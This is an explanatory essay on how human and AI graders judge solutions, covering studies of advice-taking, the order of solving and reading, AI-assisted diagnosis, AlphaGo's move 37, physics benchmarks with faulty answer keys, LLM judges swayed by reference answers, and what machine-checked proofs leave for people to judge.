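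Boudreau and colleagues also found that the penalty for novelty did not depend on the reviewer's distance from the topic. If practice in a field made reviewers reject new ideas, those closest to the topic should have penalised novelty the most, since they had the most experience with its usual methods. The result therefore gives no support to the idea that specialists are especially hostile to novel work in their own field. However, with so few proposals, the researchers could have missed a modest effect of distance, and all the reviewers were medical researchers who might share the same habits.

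## Solving first or reading first: how the order changes the judgment

Someone grading a solution can usually try the problem first. A grader who does so may become attached to their own method and reject a different one that also works. A grader who reads the supplied solution first may adopt its reasoning and miss its errors. Solving first should therefore produce more false rejections, and reading first more false acceptances.

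Whether graders solve the problem before reading the supplied solution probably matters less when the two answers match, because the match is a reason to take even an odd-looking derivation seriously. Graders' attachment to their own solution is a greater risk when the answers differ, or when the problem asks for a proof or a plan and there is no number to compare.

### How far people move towards advice

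Psychologists measure attachment to one's own answer by asking people for an estimate, showing them somebody else's and letting them revise. Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000), in *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, found that people gave advice less weight than their own opinion. They responded to the quality of the advice but discounted good and poor advice alike, according to Yaniv (2004), in *Receiving Other People's Advice*, which gives a formula for the weight:

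weight of advice = |f − i| / |a − i|

Here i is the person's initial estimate, a is the advice and f is the final estimate. The weight is 0 for someone who ignores the advice and 1 for someone who adopts it.

One of Yaniv's questions was when the Suez Canal opened. Suppose a person guesses 1905, an adviser says 1830, and the person settles on 1885. The person has moved 20 of the 75 years toward the advice, so the weight on the advice is 20/75, or about 0.27. That was also the average weight among 30 students who each answered 15 questions about dates and received a bonus for accuracy. Averaging the two dates in the example would have given 1867 or 1868, close to the actual date of 1869.

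The advice came from other students, so on average it should have been about as good as the participants' own estimates. Using it made the participants more accurate, but they would have been more accurate still if they had given it more weight. A grader who knows far more than the person who wrote a solution has a better reason to discount that solution.

Yaniv also found that people gave less weight to advice when they knew more about the subject and when the advice was further from their own estimate. If both tendencies carry over from estimating dates to judging methods, they would count against an unconventional solution graded by an expert. But Yaniv argues that people discount advice because they know the reasons for their own opinion and not for the adviser's. A written solution includes its reasons, so a grader should discount it less than people discount a bare number.

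The weight also depends on who gives the advice. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) reports weights of 0.41 for a personal AI system and 0.44 for a human expert. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), experts in computational pathology gave an AI system's advice an average weight of 0.51, and they moved towards the advice whether it would improve or worsen their estimate. In all these experiments people made their own estimate first, so the weights measure how attached they were to it, but not whether a different order would have reduced that attachment.

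### Judging one's own argument as somebody else's

People may reject a different solution because it is worse than their own, or simply because it isn't theirs. In *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning*, Trouche, Johansson and colleagues (2016) separated these explanations by having people judge their own arguments without knowing it.

In the first of two experiments, 237 people solved five short logic problems, choosing one of five answers to each and explaining their choice. They then saw each problem again with their earlier answer, alongside an answer and argument attributed to another participant, and could change their answer. On one problem, the researchers presented people's own answer and argument as the other participant's, and told them they had originally given a different answer.

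About half of the participants said afterwards that they had noticed, and the researchers left them out. The table covers the rest.

| Own argument, shown as another person's | First experiment: rejected | Second experiment: rejected |
|---|---|---|
| For the valid answer | 18 of 44 (41%) | 16 of 37 (43%) |
| For an invalid answer | 42 of 64 (66%) | 34 of 49 (69%) |
| All | 60 of 108 (56%) | 50 of 86 (58%) |

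More than half of these people rejected an argument they had thought good enough to write a few minutes earlier. They rejected invalid arguments more often than valid ones. Pooling the answers gives a d′ of about 0.6 in the first experiment and 0.7 in the second, so they had a modest ability to tell good arguments from bad. The c was only 0.1 to 0.2, so they had little general tendency to reject arguments.

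Disagreeing with these arguments helped people find their errors, but writing them as their own had not. In the second experiment, people gave a quick answer to each problem, then wrote an argument for it and could change the answer as they wrote. On the problem that the researchers later manipulated, 24% of those with a valid answer changed it, as did 20% of those with an invalid answer.

Holding a different answer helps a grader because disagreement prompts scrutiny, but it also leads people to reject valid arguments, as they did 41% to 43% of the time. That figure may be too high for people who understand their own reasoning well. Those who had answered correctly were more likely to notice the swap (64% against 41% in the first experiment), and those who noticed may have understood the problem best.

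Nobody in these experiments had practised a method, and people defended an answer they had never chosen, apparently just because they believed it was their own. However, Trouche and colleagues had no group that judged the argument without first being told of a different answer, so we don't know how many valid arguments people would have rejected anyway.

### What reading first does to one's own view

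A grader who reads a solution first may struggle to work out afterwards what they would have done themselves. Koehler and Beauregard (2006), in *Illusion of Confirmation from Exposure to Another's Hypothesis*, found that people are poor at this. In their third experiment, 88 students estimated the dates of 100 historical events. Half gave their own estimate before seeing an adviser's. The other half saw the adviser's first, then gave the estimate they would have made without it. Everyone then gave a final estimate that could take the advice into account, and judged how likely the adviser was to be close to the true date (within ten years for an estimate of 1920, with a wider margin for earlier dates).

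| | Own estimate first | Adviser's estimate first |
|---|---|---|
| Median distance of "own" estimate from adviser's | 55 years | 20 years |
| Median distance of final estimate from adviser's | 21 years | 12 years |
| Average judged chance that the adviser was close | 48.8% | 54.4% |

The students who saw the advice first gave "independent" estimates that were much nearer to it, and were then more confident in the adviser. Koehler and Beauregard call this an illusion of confirmation, because these students took the agreement as support for the advice even though the advice had helped produce it. The adviser was close for only 15 of the 100 events, so both groups were far too confident.

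Seeing the advice first changed people's "own" estimates. The two groups then gave the advice about the same deliberate weight when they moved from those estimates to their final ones. If this applies to solutions, a grader who reads a derivation and then reworks the problem as a check is likely to reproduce the derivation's approach, perhaps with its mistake, and become more confident that the derivation is right.

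Reading first can also improve accuracy. Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel (2012), in *Exploiting the Wisdom of Others to Make Better Decisions*, asked people to estimate the calories in various foods using several other people's estimates. Some participants saw a letter instead of the food's name, so they could not form their own view first. In the third study, their average error was 64 calories, compared with 78 for people who knew the food from the start. When they then learned the name and could revise their estimates, their average error was 66. While the name was hidden, they were less confident than the others, even though they were more accurate.

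This result depends on having several advisers whose errors partly cancel out. A simple average of the advice would have been more accurate than either group. A grader with one supplied solution has nothing to average and can't check that solution without seeing the problem.

The experiments suggest that graders can't avoid becoming attached to an answer simply by not writing one down. In the first study, participants who knew the food gave an initial estimate before seeing the advice. In the second, nobody asked them for one, yet their average error was 76 calories in both studies. Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel conclude that people form an opinion as soon as they know what the question is. An expert who recognises a type of problem probably thinks of the usual method just as quickly, as the chess players did with the smothered mate, and so may have a method in mind before reading the solution.

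### Clinicians who saw suggestions before or after their own diagnosis

Students guessing dates have little expertise to be attached to. Researchers have also varied the order for professionals, mostly in medicine, where hospitals must decide when a doctor should see an AI system's output.

In *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022), 19 veterinary radiologists examined 40 X-rays of dogs and judged which of 33 possible findings were present in each. One group saw an AI's conclusions together with the X-ray. The other recorded provisional answers, then saw the conclusions and could revise. The radiologists who answered first agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong, and they rarely changed their answers. Those who saw the AI's conclusions from the start relied too much on the wrong ones, so they gained little accuracy even though the AI was more accurate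 than the radiologists.

The order therefore seems to have changed how readily the radiologists accepted the AI's conclusions more than how well they distinguished correct ones from incorrect ones. The order made little difference for potentially life-threatening findings, perhaps because the radiologists checked those carefully either way. Answering first did not take longer overall.

Fogliato and colleagues counted a finding as present if at least half of a panel of 10 to 13 radiologists had reported it, so their study could not have detected a correct reading that most specialists would miss. If the AI had correctly reported a finding that most of the panel overlooked, the researchers would have scored the AI's report as an error and a radiologist who followed it as over-reliant.

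Two other trials measured how accurately doctors diagnosed patients from written case details. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, randomly assigned 70 American doctors to see an AI system's analysis before or after giving their own, and scored their reasoning, final diagnosis and proposed next steps. The AI was a customised GPT-4, which current models far surpass. Kostopoulou, Rosen and colleagues (2014), in *Early diagnostic suggestions improve accuracy of GPs*, gave 297 British family doctors nine simulated patients. Some doctors saw a list of possible diagnoses before they began asking questions, some saw one only after giving a diagnosis, and some saw none.

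| Trial | No suggestions | Own diagnosis first | Suggestions first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everett and colleagues, average score | 75% | 82% | 85% |
| Kostopoulou and colleagues, correct diagnoses | 63% | 65% | 69% |

In the American trial, the three-point difference between the two orders could easily be due to chance (95% interval −1.7 to 7.6), and the trial was too small to detect a difference of that size reliably. On the final diagnosis and next steps alone, doctors who saw the AI's analysis first scored 8.9% higher (95% interval about 1 to 16), according to the 2026 version of the trial report.

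Worse advice may explain that gap better than the doctors' attachment to their own answers. The doctors who answered first were not especially stubborn. After they saw the AI's analysis, their scores on these items rose in 52 cases and fell in 12. But they had to paste their answers into the system, and in a sample of 29 of their cases, the AI's list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time. When the AI went first, its list included all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses in only 3% of cases. Everett and colleagues suggest that the AI anchored on what the doctor had written, even though it was instructed to analyse the case independently. An analysis that repeats a doctor's own diagnoses gives the doctor little reason to reconsider them. Testing the effect of attachment alone would require generating the AI's analysis before the doctor answers and revealing it afterwards.

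The British trial comes closer to testing a correct but less familiar solution. In every case, a more common disease could explain some of the symptoms, as irritable bowel syndrome could for a patient with ovarian cancer. The researchers cite Luchins and suggest that a doctor who has settled on a cause may develop a set and become less open to suggestions. Doctors who saw the list first were more accurate than those who saw no list, but showing the list later made no reliable difference.

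That is what we would expect if committing to the common diagnosis made doctors reject the right one. But the early list named about 17 diseases without arguing for any of them, and doctors who saw it could still ask questions to test them. The list may therefore have helped doctors find the diagnosis rather than judge it fairly. The late list differed too, because it left out diseases the doctor's questions had already ruled out. If years of practice strengthened the set, late suggestions should have helped experienced doctors least, but Kostopoulou and colleagues found no sign that the effect of the lists depended on experience.

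### Experts who noticed errors and left their ratings alone

People who judge first may recognize that advice is right or wrong without acting on it. *EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) recorded both how far experts agreed with an AI judge and whether they changed their own ratings. Twelve people with teaching experience rated 12 teaching videos from 1 to 5 on ten qualities, such as factual accuracy and pacing. For each rating, they then saw the AI judge's score and reasons, rated their agreement on another five-point scale, and could revise their own rating. The researchers had replaced some of the AI's scores with ones that were wrong by at least two points. They warned the experts that the AI could be wrong but did not mention the planted errors.

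| | Planted errors | Correct AI scores |
|---|---|---|
| Experts disagreed (1 or 2 out of 5) | 44% | 10% |
| Experts revised their own rating | 21% | 17% |

If we treat any agreement score above 2 as acceptance, the experts accepted 90% of the correct scores and 56% of the planted errors. Their d′ was about 1.1, so they could partly distinguish correct scores from errors, and their c was about −0.7, so they leaned towards acceptance. Counting a neutral 3 as acceptance exaggerates this bias, but judging first had not made the experts strict. They caught 55% of four-point errors but only 29% of two-point errors.

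The experts' low rate of revision is harder to interpret, because keeping a rating can be the right response. It is right when the expert's rating was sound and the AI's score contains a planted error, or when the AI's score is correct and the expert already agrees with it. When experts did revise after seeing a planted error, only 17% of the changes moved towards it. Keeping a rating is a mistake only when the expert was wrong and the AI was right, and the overall rate doesn't separate out those cases. Such cases did occur, since all 12 experts had accepted a biology video that placed the copying of DNA at the wrong stage of cell division, and the AI judge pointed out the error.

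On the scores the researchers had not altered, the experts' average error fell from 0.87 points to 0.73 after they saw the AI's output. But no group rated the videos twice without the AI, so part of the improvement could come from a second look. Every expert also rated before seeing the AI's scores, so the study can't show whether they would have caught fewer planted errors in the reverse order. And they were judging another judge's score, not a worked solution. Still, an organisation that collected only their final ratings would have missed most of what they noticed, so it makes sense to ask graders separately whether they agree with the advice.

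### Choosing an order

Solving first helps people avoid accepting wrong solutions, while reading first helps them avoid rejecting correct ones. The study of radiologists gives the most direct evidence, because the researchers varied the order and looked at both correct and incorrect advice. Which order produces fewer errors overall depends on how often the supplied solutions are right.

Suppose a grader who solves first accepts 69% of correct solutions and 16% of wrong ones, and a grader who reads first accepts 84% and 31%. Both have a d′ of about 1.5.

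| 100 solutions, of which | Errors when solving first | Errors when reading first |
|---|---|---|
| 90 are correct | 29.5 | 17.5 |
| 50 are correct | 23.5 | 23.5 |
| 10 are correct | 17.5 | 29.5 |

This may be why seeing the AI's analysis first did no harm in the American trial. The AI working alone averaged 87%, so following it was usually a good idea. The same order would be a poor choice for someone checking work that is nearly always right, if missing a mistake does far more harm than rejecting correct work.

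An organisation with two graders could have one solve the problem before reading the solution and the other read the solution first. It could then recheck any solution they disagree on. The two should make different errors more often than a pair who work in the same order. Giving the first grader a reference solution would not be quite the same as having them solve the problem, because they would then be comparing against someone else's method.

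None of these experiments varies whether people solve the problem first or read the solution first when the worked solution is correct but unconventional. The British trial includes an uncommon correct answer but no argument for it, and the other experiments compare answers, not methods.

Solving first might affect how people judge an unusual solution, since chess experts who had already found the familiar mate were slower to find the other one when it was the only one that worked. To test this, researchers could ask experts to grade correct and wrong solutions that all end in the right answer, some by the usual method and some by an unusual one. Half of the experts would solve each problem before grading. If solving first attaches people to a method, it should increase how often they wrongly reject correct solutions much more for the unusual method than for the usual one. If it only makes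 people check more carefully, they should catch more of the wrong solutions by either method without rejecting more of the correct ones.

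## Experts grading the work of AI systems

AI systems don't learn their methods the way people do, so experts who grade their work may see solutions that nobody in their field would have tried. In the best-known early example, experienced players of the board game Go watched a program make a move that looked like a mistake.

### Move 37

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program built by Google DeepMind, played five games of Go against Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest professionals. Two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid and try to surround territory. On move 37 of the second game, AlphaGo placed a stone diagonally next to one of Lee's, on the fifth line from the edge. Players often make this kind of move on the fourth line, but on the fifth it normally gives the opponent too much territory along the side. According to AlphaGo's model of human play, a person would choose this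 move about once in 10,000 times.

Michael Redmond, a professional of the highest rank commentating in English, called the move very strange. His co-commentator, Chris Garlock, thought it was a mistake. Fan Hui, a professional who had lost to AlphaGo five months earlier, also found it odd at first but later thought it was beautiful. AlphaGo won the game, and Lee later said the move had convinced him the program was creative.

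The win is weak evidence that the move was good, because the game went on for another 174 moves. Nobody can decisively check a single Go move so early in a game, so the experts had to rely on their judgment, much like the chess specialists who doubted the pawn push. Only Garlock called the move wrong, which is a stronger criticism than calling it strange.

Suspicion of AlphaGo's strange moves was still reasonable. Move 37 was not a mistake, but in the fourth game AlphaGo misjudged the position after an unexpected move by Lee, played several odd moves that were bad, and lost.

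### Grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's moves

AlphaZero, a later DeepMind program, learned chess by playing against itself, without human games to copy. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) searched its internal workings for chess ideas that people did not already use but could learn. They then tried to teach some of these ideas to four grandmasters.

In the study, the players first chose moves in a set of positions without help, then saw AlphaZero's choices, and finally worked on new positions that called for the same ideas. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

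| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0% | 42% |
| Second | 33% | 58% |
| Third | 25% | 42% |
| Fourth | 38% | 44% |

These percentages fit 12 positions per phase for the first three players and 16 for the fourth. If those counts are right, the group found 13 of 52 moves before seeing AlphaZero's choices and 24 after. All four players improved, but no comparison group practised without seeing those choices, so some of the gain could come from easier positions or from getting used to the task. The player who found no moves at first also had the most room to improve.

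The second phase comes closest to judging a supplied solution, but the players were scored in the phases before and after it, when they had to find moves themselves. Their improvement still suggests that they took the unfamiliar moves seriously enough to learn from them, rather than dismissing them as errors.

Still, the players sometimes mentioned AlphaZero's move while thinking and then chose another, which Schut and colleagues describe as overthinking. As with the pawn push, they had thought of the move but judged it worse than another.

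These were errors only if AlphaZero was right. It plays far better than any person, but a player who picked a different move scored nothing, even if that move was almost as good.

### Physics answers that did not match the key

In chess the program's choice served as the answer key, but in most current grading human experts write the key and the AI system's answer has to match it. For *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected 50 unpublished research calculations from specialists in theoretical physics. A typical calculation would take a world expert about a day or less. The best system, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, got 49 of the 50 right when it could search the web.

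Astra's score was lower at first because Chandra and colleagues marked several more of its answers wrong. They then looked again with the specialists who had supplied the problems and found subtle errors in the original solutions. Once the specialists had corrected these, Astra's answer was right in every case. Chandra and colleagues do not say how many cases there were beyond "several", and they do not describe the errors. Nor do they report that Astra pointed them out. People found the mistakes after Astra's answers disagreed with the key.

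An unfamiliar method can't have caused these false rejections, because the grading compared only final numbers. The researchers had added specific values to problems whose answers were formulas, so that a program could do the comparison. Comparing only final numbers also leaves no way to notice that the answer key is wrong.

A mental set could have contributed to the faulty answer keys. Many contributors created their problem by changing parameters in one of their own recent papers and adapting the original calculation. A step that was right in the paper may not hold for the new values, and the contributor who wrote it has more reason than anyone to trust it. This is only a guess, since an outside reader couldn't distinguish such an error from an ordinary slip.

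Faulty answer keys are common in this kind of test. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), Ansari, Sun and colleagues had physicists examine six sets of physics problems that researchers use to compare AI systems. The physicists sorted the apparent errors by cause.

| Problem set | Faulty question or reference | Grader's error | AI system's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLE-Physics | 86 | 4 | 8 |
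| PHYBench | 13 | 40 | 3 |
| PRISM-Physics | 26 | 48 | 0 |
| UGPhysics | 18 | 3 | 1 |
| CritPt | 21 | – | 5 |
| CMT-Benchmark | 30 | – | 2 |
| All | 194 | 95 | 19 |

Only 19 of the 308 cases, about 6%, were real errors by the AI system. For the first four sets, the physicists checked only questions on which every attempt by one model, GPT-5.6-Sol, had been marked wrong. This helped them find correct answers that had been marked wrong, but they couldn't find wrong answers that had been marked correct in those sets, so the totals don't show how often grading goes wrong overall.

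Most of the 95 grading errors came from programs that compare answers by fixed rules. One problem asks for the tension in a rope tied around three balls of weight P, with a fourth ball on top. The answer key has √6P/18, and the model answered P/(3√6). The two are equal, since multiplying the top and bottom of the second by √6 gives the first, but the program gave the model's answer no credit because it was written differently.

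Other cases involved assumptions that an expert takes for granted. A CritPt question about a model of magnetism did not specify which of two standard conventions to use for the strength of the interaction, and the resulting energies differ by a factor of four. A physicist who always uses the same convention could easily write that question without noticing the omission, then mark an answer based on the other convention as wrong.

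That is the closest thing to a rejected method in this audit. Ansari and colleagues accepted any derivation that led to the right answer and did not record which methods were unusual. Their results therefore can't show whether experts who read the working would have judged an unfamiliar method less fairly.

### What a reference solution does to a grader

A reference solution might keep a grader from marking down unfamiliar work that reaches the same answer, but it might also make the grader expect the same steps or wording. The best evidence on this comes from AI graders, not human ones.

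In *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026), Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues had five language models mark 1,151 answers to school and university physics questions. An older model had written the answers, and three human markers had already scored them. The models marked each answer without a reference solution, with the correct one, and with one that the researchers had deliberately corrupted, for example by flipping a sign or doubling the main number.

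With the correct solution, the models' average error relative to the human marks fell from 12.7% to 8.3% of the available marks. The clearest disagreements, in which all five models gave the opposite verdict to the human markers, changed in different directions.

| All five models disagreed with the human markers | No reference | Correct reference |
|---|---|---|
| Full marks for an answer that deserved none | 13 | 2 |
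| No marks for an answer that deserved full marks | 9 | 12 |

Giving the models a reference answer sharply reduced the number of wrong answers that all five accepted, because most of these answers looked plausible but had the wrong number, and the models could now compare it with the correct one. The reference did not help with correct answers that the models rejected over rounding, a rough estimate or different wording. For example, all five models rejected 9.361 yards as the difference in length between a 100-metre pitch and a 100-yard one, although it rounds to the textbook's answer of 9.4.

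The rise in false rejections is small, from 1.4% to 1.8% of the 652 answers that the human markers gave full marks, and could be due to chance. The researchers also changed the instructions when they supplied a solution, telling the models to compare the answer with it and to be strict. Strict instructions alone could produce more false rejections, even though the researchers also told the models to give credit for a correct alternative method.

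With the corrupted reference, the average error rose much more, to 31.6% of the available marks. All five models gave no marks to five answers that the human markers had scored as fully correct. Each of these answers was worth several marks and had sound working.

A second study shows how a grader can reason its way to such a verdict. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) took 237 step-by-step AI-written solutions to hard physics questions and asked other models whether each contained an error and, if so, where the first one was. In the main experiment, seven models saw the same solution twice, once with the true answer and once with a false one that the researchers described as certainly correct.

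| False answer supplied | Solutions | Share judged to contain an error |
|---|---|---|
| Contradicts a sound solution | 50 | Rose by 58 percentage points |
| Agrees with a flawed solution | 82 | Fell by 66 percentage points |

When the false reference answer contradicted a sound solution, the models reported a nonexistent error at a step inside the reasoning, not just a wrong conclusion, in 82.9% of the newly rejected cases. When the false answer agreed with a flawed solution, they missed more errors than they did with no reference answer.

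Even giving the models the true answer helped less than the overall scores suggested. It made them much better at catching solutions with wrong answers, but it showed no sign of helping them catch errors in solutions whose answers were right. Of the 154 solutions with correct answers, 24 contained a real error, and a grader who checks only the answer will accept all 24.

People might invent errors in the same way. An expert who trusts the answer key and sees a different answer will conclude that the solution contains a mistake, and is likely to suspect the step that looks least familiar. A faulty key would then convince the expert that there is an error, and a mental set would determine which step they blame. Neither study tested this on people, but teaching experts accepted over half of an AI judge's planted errors, so people can be too trusting as well.

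The second study does give some evidence about people who check AI reasoning. In a pilot, six annotators read the same 18 solutions. Pairs of annotators agreed 93% of the time on whether the final answer was correct and 86% of the time on whether the solution contained an error, but only 43% of the time on which step was the first mistake. Graders' verdicts may therefore be much more reliable than their reasons for them.

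AI graders may also do worse on solutions that differ from what AI systems usually write. In *RealMath-Eval* (2026), Mao, Xu and colleagues gave four models a reference answer and a marking scheme, and asked them to mark high-school students' exam solutions. The highest rate of agreement between a model and the human expert was 38% on the students' solutions and 68% on AI-written solutions to the same problems. A second human marker agreed with the first on 82% of a sample of the students' solutions.

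Many of the errors were in the students' favour, although this result looks like a preference for the familiar. The researchers examined 64 cases in which one model's mark differed from the expert's by at least two points. Only 18 involved skipped steps or an unusual layout. In the others, the model mainly gave credit for work that the expert had penalised, or overlooked a gap in the logic. Unfamiliar solutions seem to have reduced these models' ability to tell sound work from flawed work more than they made the marking stricter.

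### Wrong answers that follow the textbook

Students can make the opposite error to the graders who rejected Astra's answers, by accepting wrong ones. Thota, Rafatirad and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Interaction*, had 24 undergraduates compare AI answers to ten questions about digital circuits. For each question, the students chose two of three AI systems and decided whether the first, the second, both or neither had answered correctly. None of the systems matched the official solution on any of the first seven questions, yet the students accepted a wrong answer as correct in 68% of their judgments on those questions.

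Many wrong answers followed a textbook pattern that did not fit the circuit. A three-bit counter, for example, is a circuit with three storage elements that normally counts from 0 to 7 as a clock ticks, then starts again. An extra wire can send the count back to 0 after 4. If a system recognises a three-bit counter and describes the normal sequence, its answer will be fluent but wrong. A student has to trace the signals tick by tick to catch the error.

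A mental set that makes people accept familiar solutions too easily would be expected to produce this error. But the study did not compare wrong answers that followed a familiar pattern with wrong answers that did not, so the students may have accepted anything that was clearly written. They also knew which company's system had written each answer. And since every answer to these seven questions was wrong, we can't know whether the students couldn't tell right answers from wrong ones or were only lenient.

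The figure also depends on the official solutions. Thota and colleagues had another AI system compare the answers with these solutions and counted any deviation as a failure. After the physics audits, it would be worth having a specialist check a few of the seven by hand. If an official solution were wrong, or an answer differed from it only in form, some of the students would have been right.

Experts have better ways of checking, but they could make similar errors. One TheoPhysEval problem concerns black holes in four dimensions. Two weaker systems answered it using formulas from a published paper on the five-dimensional case. A grader who knew the paper would recognise every formula and might not check the number of dimensions. Comparing the answers with the numerical key revealed the error at once, so a key is valuable when it is reliable, despite the harm a faulty one does.

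### Training an AI system on the grades

Developers can use grades to train an AI system as well as to measure it. In the simplest form of this training, the system tries many solutions, a grader scores them, and the system is adjusted to produce more of the kinds that score well. Ansari and colleagues warn that flawed grades could reinforce wrong behaviour and penalise correct reasoning.

An invented example shows how large the effect could be. Suppose a grader treats two methods differently.

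| Method | Correct work accepted | Wrong work accepted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 95% | 20% | 2.49 | −0.40 |
| Unfamiliar | 70% | 10% | 1.81 | 0.38 |

If a method gives the right answer with probability p, the share of its solutions that the grader accepts is

pH + (1 − p)F

where H and F are the two acceptance rates in the table. Let the familiar method be right 80% of the time and the unfamiliar one 95% of the time.

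Familiar: 0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.20 = 0.80

Unfamiliar: 0.95 × 0.70 + 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.67

The familiar method gets the higher score even though it is worse. Making the unfamiliar method more accurate would not help, because it would score only 0.70 even if it never failed. The familiar method's accuracy could drop to about 63% before its score fell to 0.67.

Suppose the system starts by using each method half the time, and each round of training multiplies a method's share by its score, then rescales the two shares to add up to 100%. Real training is more complicated, but the shares would move in the same direction.

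| Rounds of training | Use of familiar method | Solutions accepted | Solutions actually correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 73.5% | 87.5% |
| 10 | 85% | 78.1% | 82.2% |
| 20 | 97% | 79.6% | 80.4% |

The developer sees the scores go up while the system gets worse, and can't detect the decline from the grades because the same grader produces all of them. After enough training, the system uses the unfamiliar method so rarely that graders have little chance to get used to it.

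This grader is both stricter about unfamiliar work and less able to tell good from bad. Strictness alone would do harm. A grader with a d′ of 2.49 for both methods, who accepted 80% of correct unfamiliar work and 5% of wrong unfamiliar work, would still give the better method a score of only 0.76. A developer should therefore measure strictness as well as sensitivity. If the grader in the original example still accepted 10% of wrong unfamiliar work, they would have to accept at least 84% of correct unfamiliar work to reverse the ranking.

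No study has measured these four rates for expert graders, so the example shows only what could happen. A developer could measure them by giving graders solutions whose correctness is known, sorted by method. It could also send a random sample of rejected solutions to a second, slower check. Sampling only answers that disagree with the key would catch faulty keys, as it did for the physics problems, but would miss correct answers whose reasoning graders had marked down.

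### What a machine-checked proof leaves to judge

In mathematics, a program can do part of the judging. A proof assistant such as Lean checks each inference in a proof written in a formal language. If Lean accepts the proof, the conclusion follows from the stated assumptions, however odd the method looks to a specialist. Specialists then don't have to judge the steps themselves, a task in which a mental set could make them distrust an odd step or accept a familiar one too easily.

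Mathematicians have needed such checks in 2026 because AI systems have been solving problems that specialists had failed to solve for decades. Chandra and colleagues cite several results that come with formal proofs. In September OpenAI released a formal proof for the Navier–Stokes problem, the question of whether the equations for fluid flow always have smooth solutions. The proof shows that a solution can break down in a finite time. Another proof settles a conjecture about percolation, the study of random connections in a grid.

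The checker cannot determine whether the formal statement expresses the intended problem. A person still has to judge that by reading the statement and all the definitions it relies on. For Navier–Stokes, the official prize description lists four statements, and a proof of any one would settle the question. Two are claims that smooth solutions always exist, and two are claims that they can break down. Only the two about breakdown allow an outside force on the fluid. Someone reading the formal proof has to check, condition by condition, that its statement matches one of the four.

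The percolation result shows how much can depend on one condition, in this case that the grid has at least two dimensions. The model keeps each link between neighbouring points of an endless grid with probability p. Below a critical value of p, every connected cluster is finite, and above it an infinite one appears. The conjecture is that in two or more dimensions there is no infinite cluster exactly at the critical value. In one dimension the grid is a line, and the critical value is 1 because a single missing link cuts the line. At p = 1 no link is missing, so the whole line is one infinite cluster. The claim is therefore false in one dimension, and a formal version that included that case could not be proved.

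Problems can also go wrong in the other direction, when a slip in the wording makes a hard question trivial. Another of the cited cases is problem 728 in a catalogue of questions that Paul Erdős posed, for which an AI system produced a Lean proof. The problem asks for infinitely many whole numbers a, b and n for which a!b! divides n!(a + b − n)!, with a + b larger than n by more than a certain margin. Read literally, the problem has an easy answer, because if a equals n, then a + b − n equals b and the two products are the same. Lean would accept that argument. Mathematicians had to work out which further restriction Erdős intended before they could say whether a proof answered the question.

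Formal languages also have conventions that can mislead a reader. In Lean, subtracting 5 from 2 gives 0 if both are natural numbers, because no natural number is negative, and dividing by zero gives 0. A formula that looks the same as one in a textbook can therefore mean something different. An author can also add an unproved assumption, so the reader has to check the list of assumptions, which Lean can print.

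So the risk of a false acceptance moves from the proof to the statement. Someone who has known a conjecture for years may read what they expect to see and fill in a missing condition from memory, much as people asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark often fail to notice that it should be Noah. Slow reading therefore matters most when the statement looks familiar.

A reader can test the definitions by asking for formal proofs of known facts. If the percolation definitions are right, Lean should accept a proof that the critical value is 1 on a line and 1/2 on a square grid. A definition that gives any other value is wrong, and a reader can see that without experience with the main proof's method.

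Even a correct proof of the right statement may not satisfy everyone. A long machine-written proof can convince a mathematician that a result is true without showing why, as the Monty Hall simulation did with Erdős. Human judges still decide whether a proof explains anything or deserves publication in a journal, and they may well prefer methods they know.

Most graders of AI work have no such checker. In physics, someone has to choose the equations that describe the situation before anything can be proved, and in medicine or grant review there may be no formal statement at all. Even in TheoPhysEval, where every problem has a definite numerical answer, the researchers found after the final runs that two questions did not specify a convention. They changed the answer key to allow for the conventions the AI systems had used.
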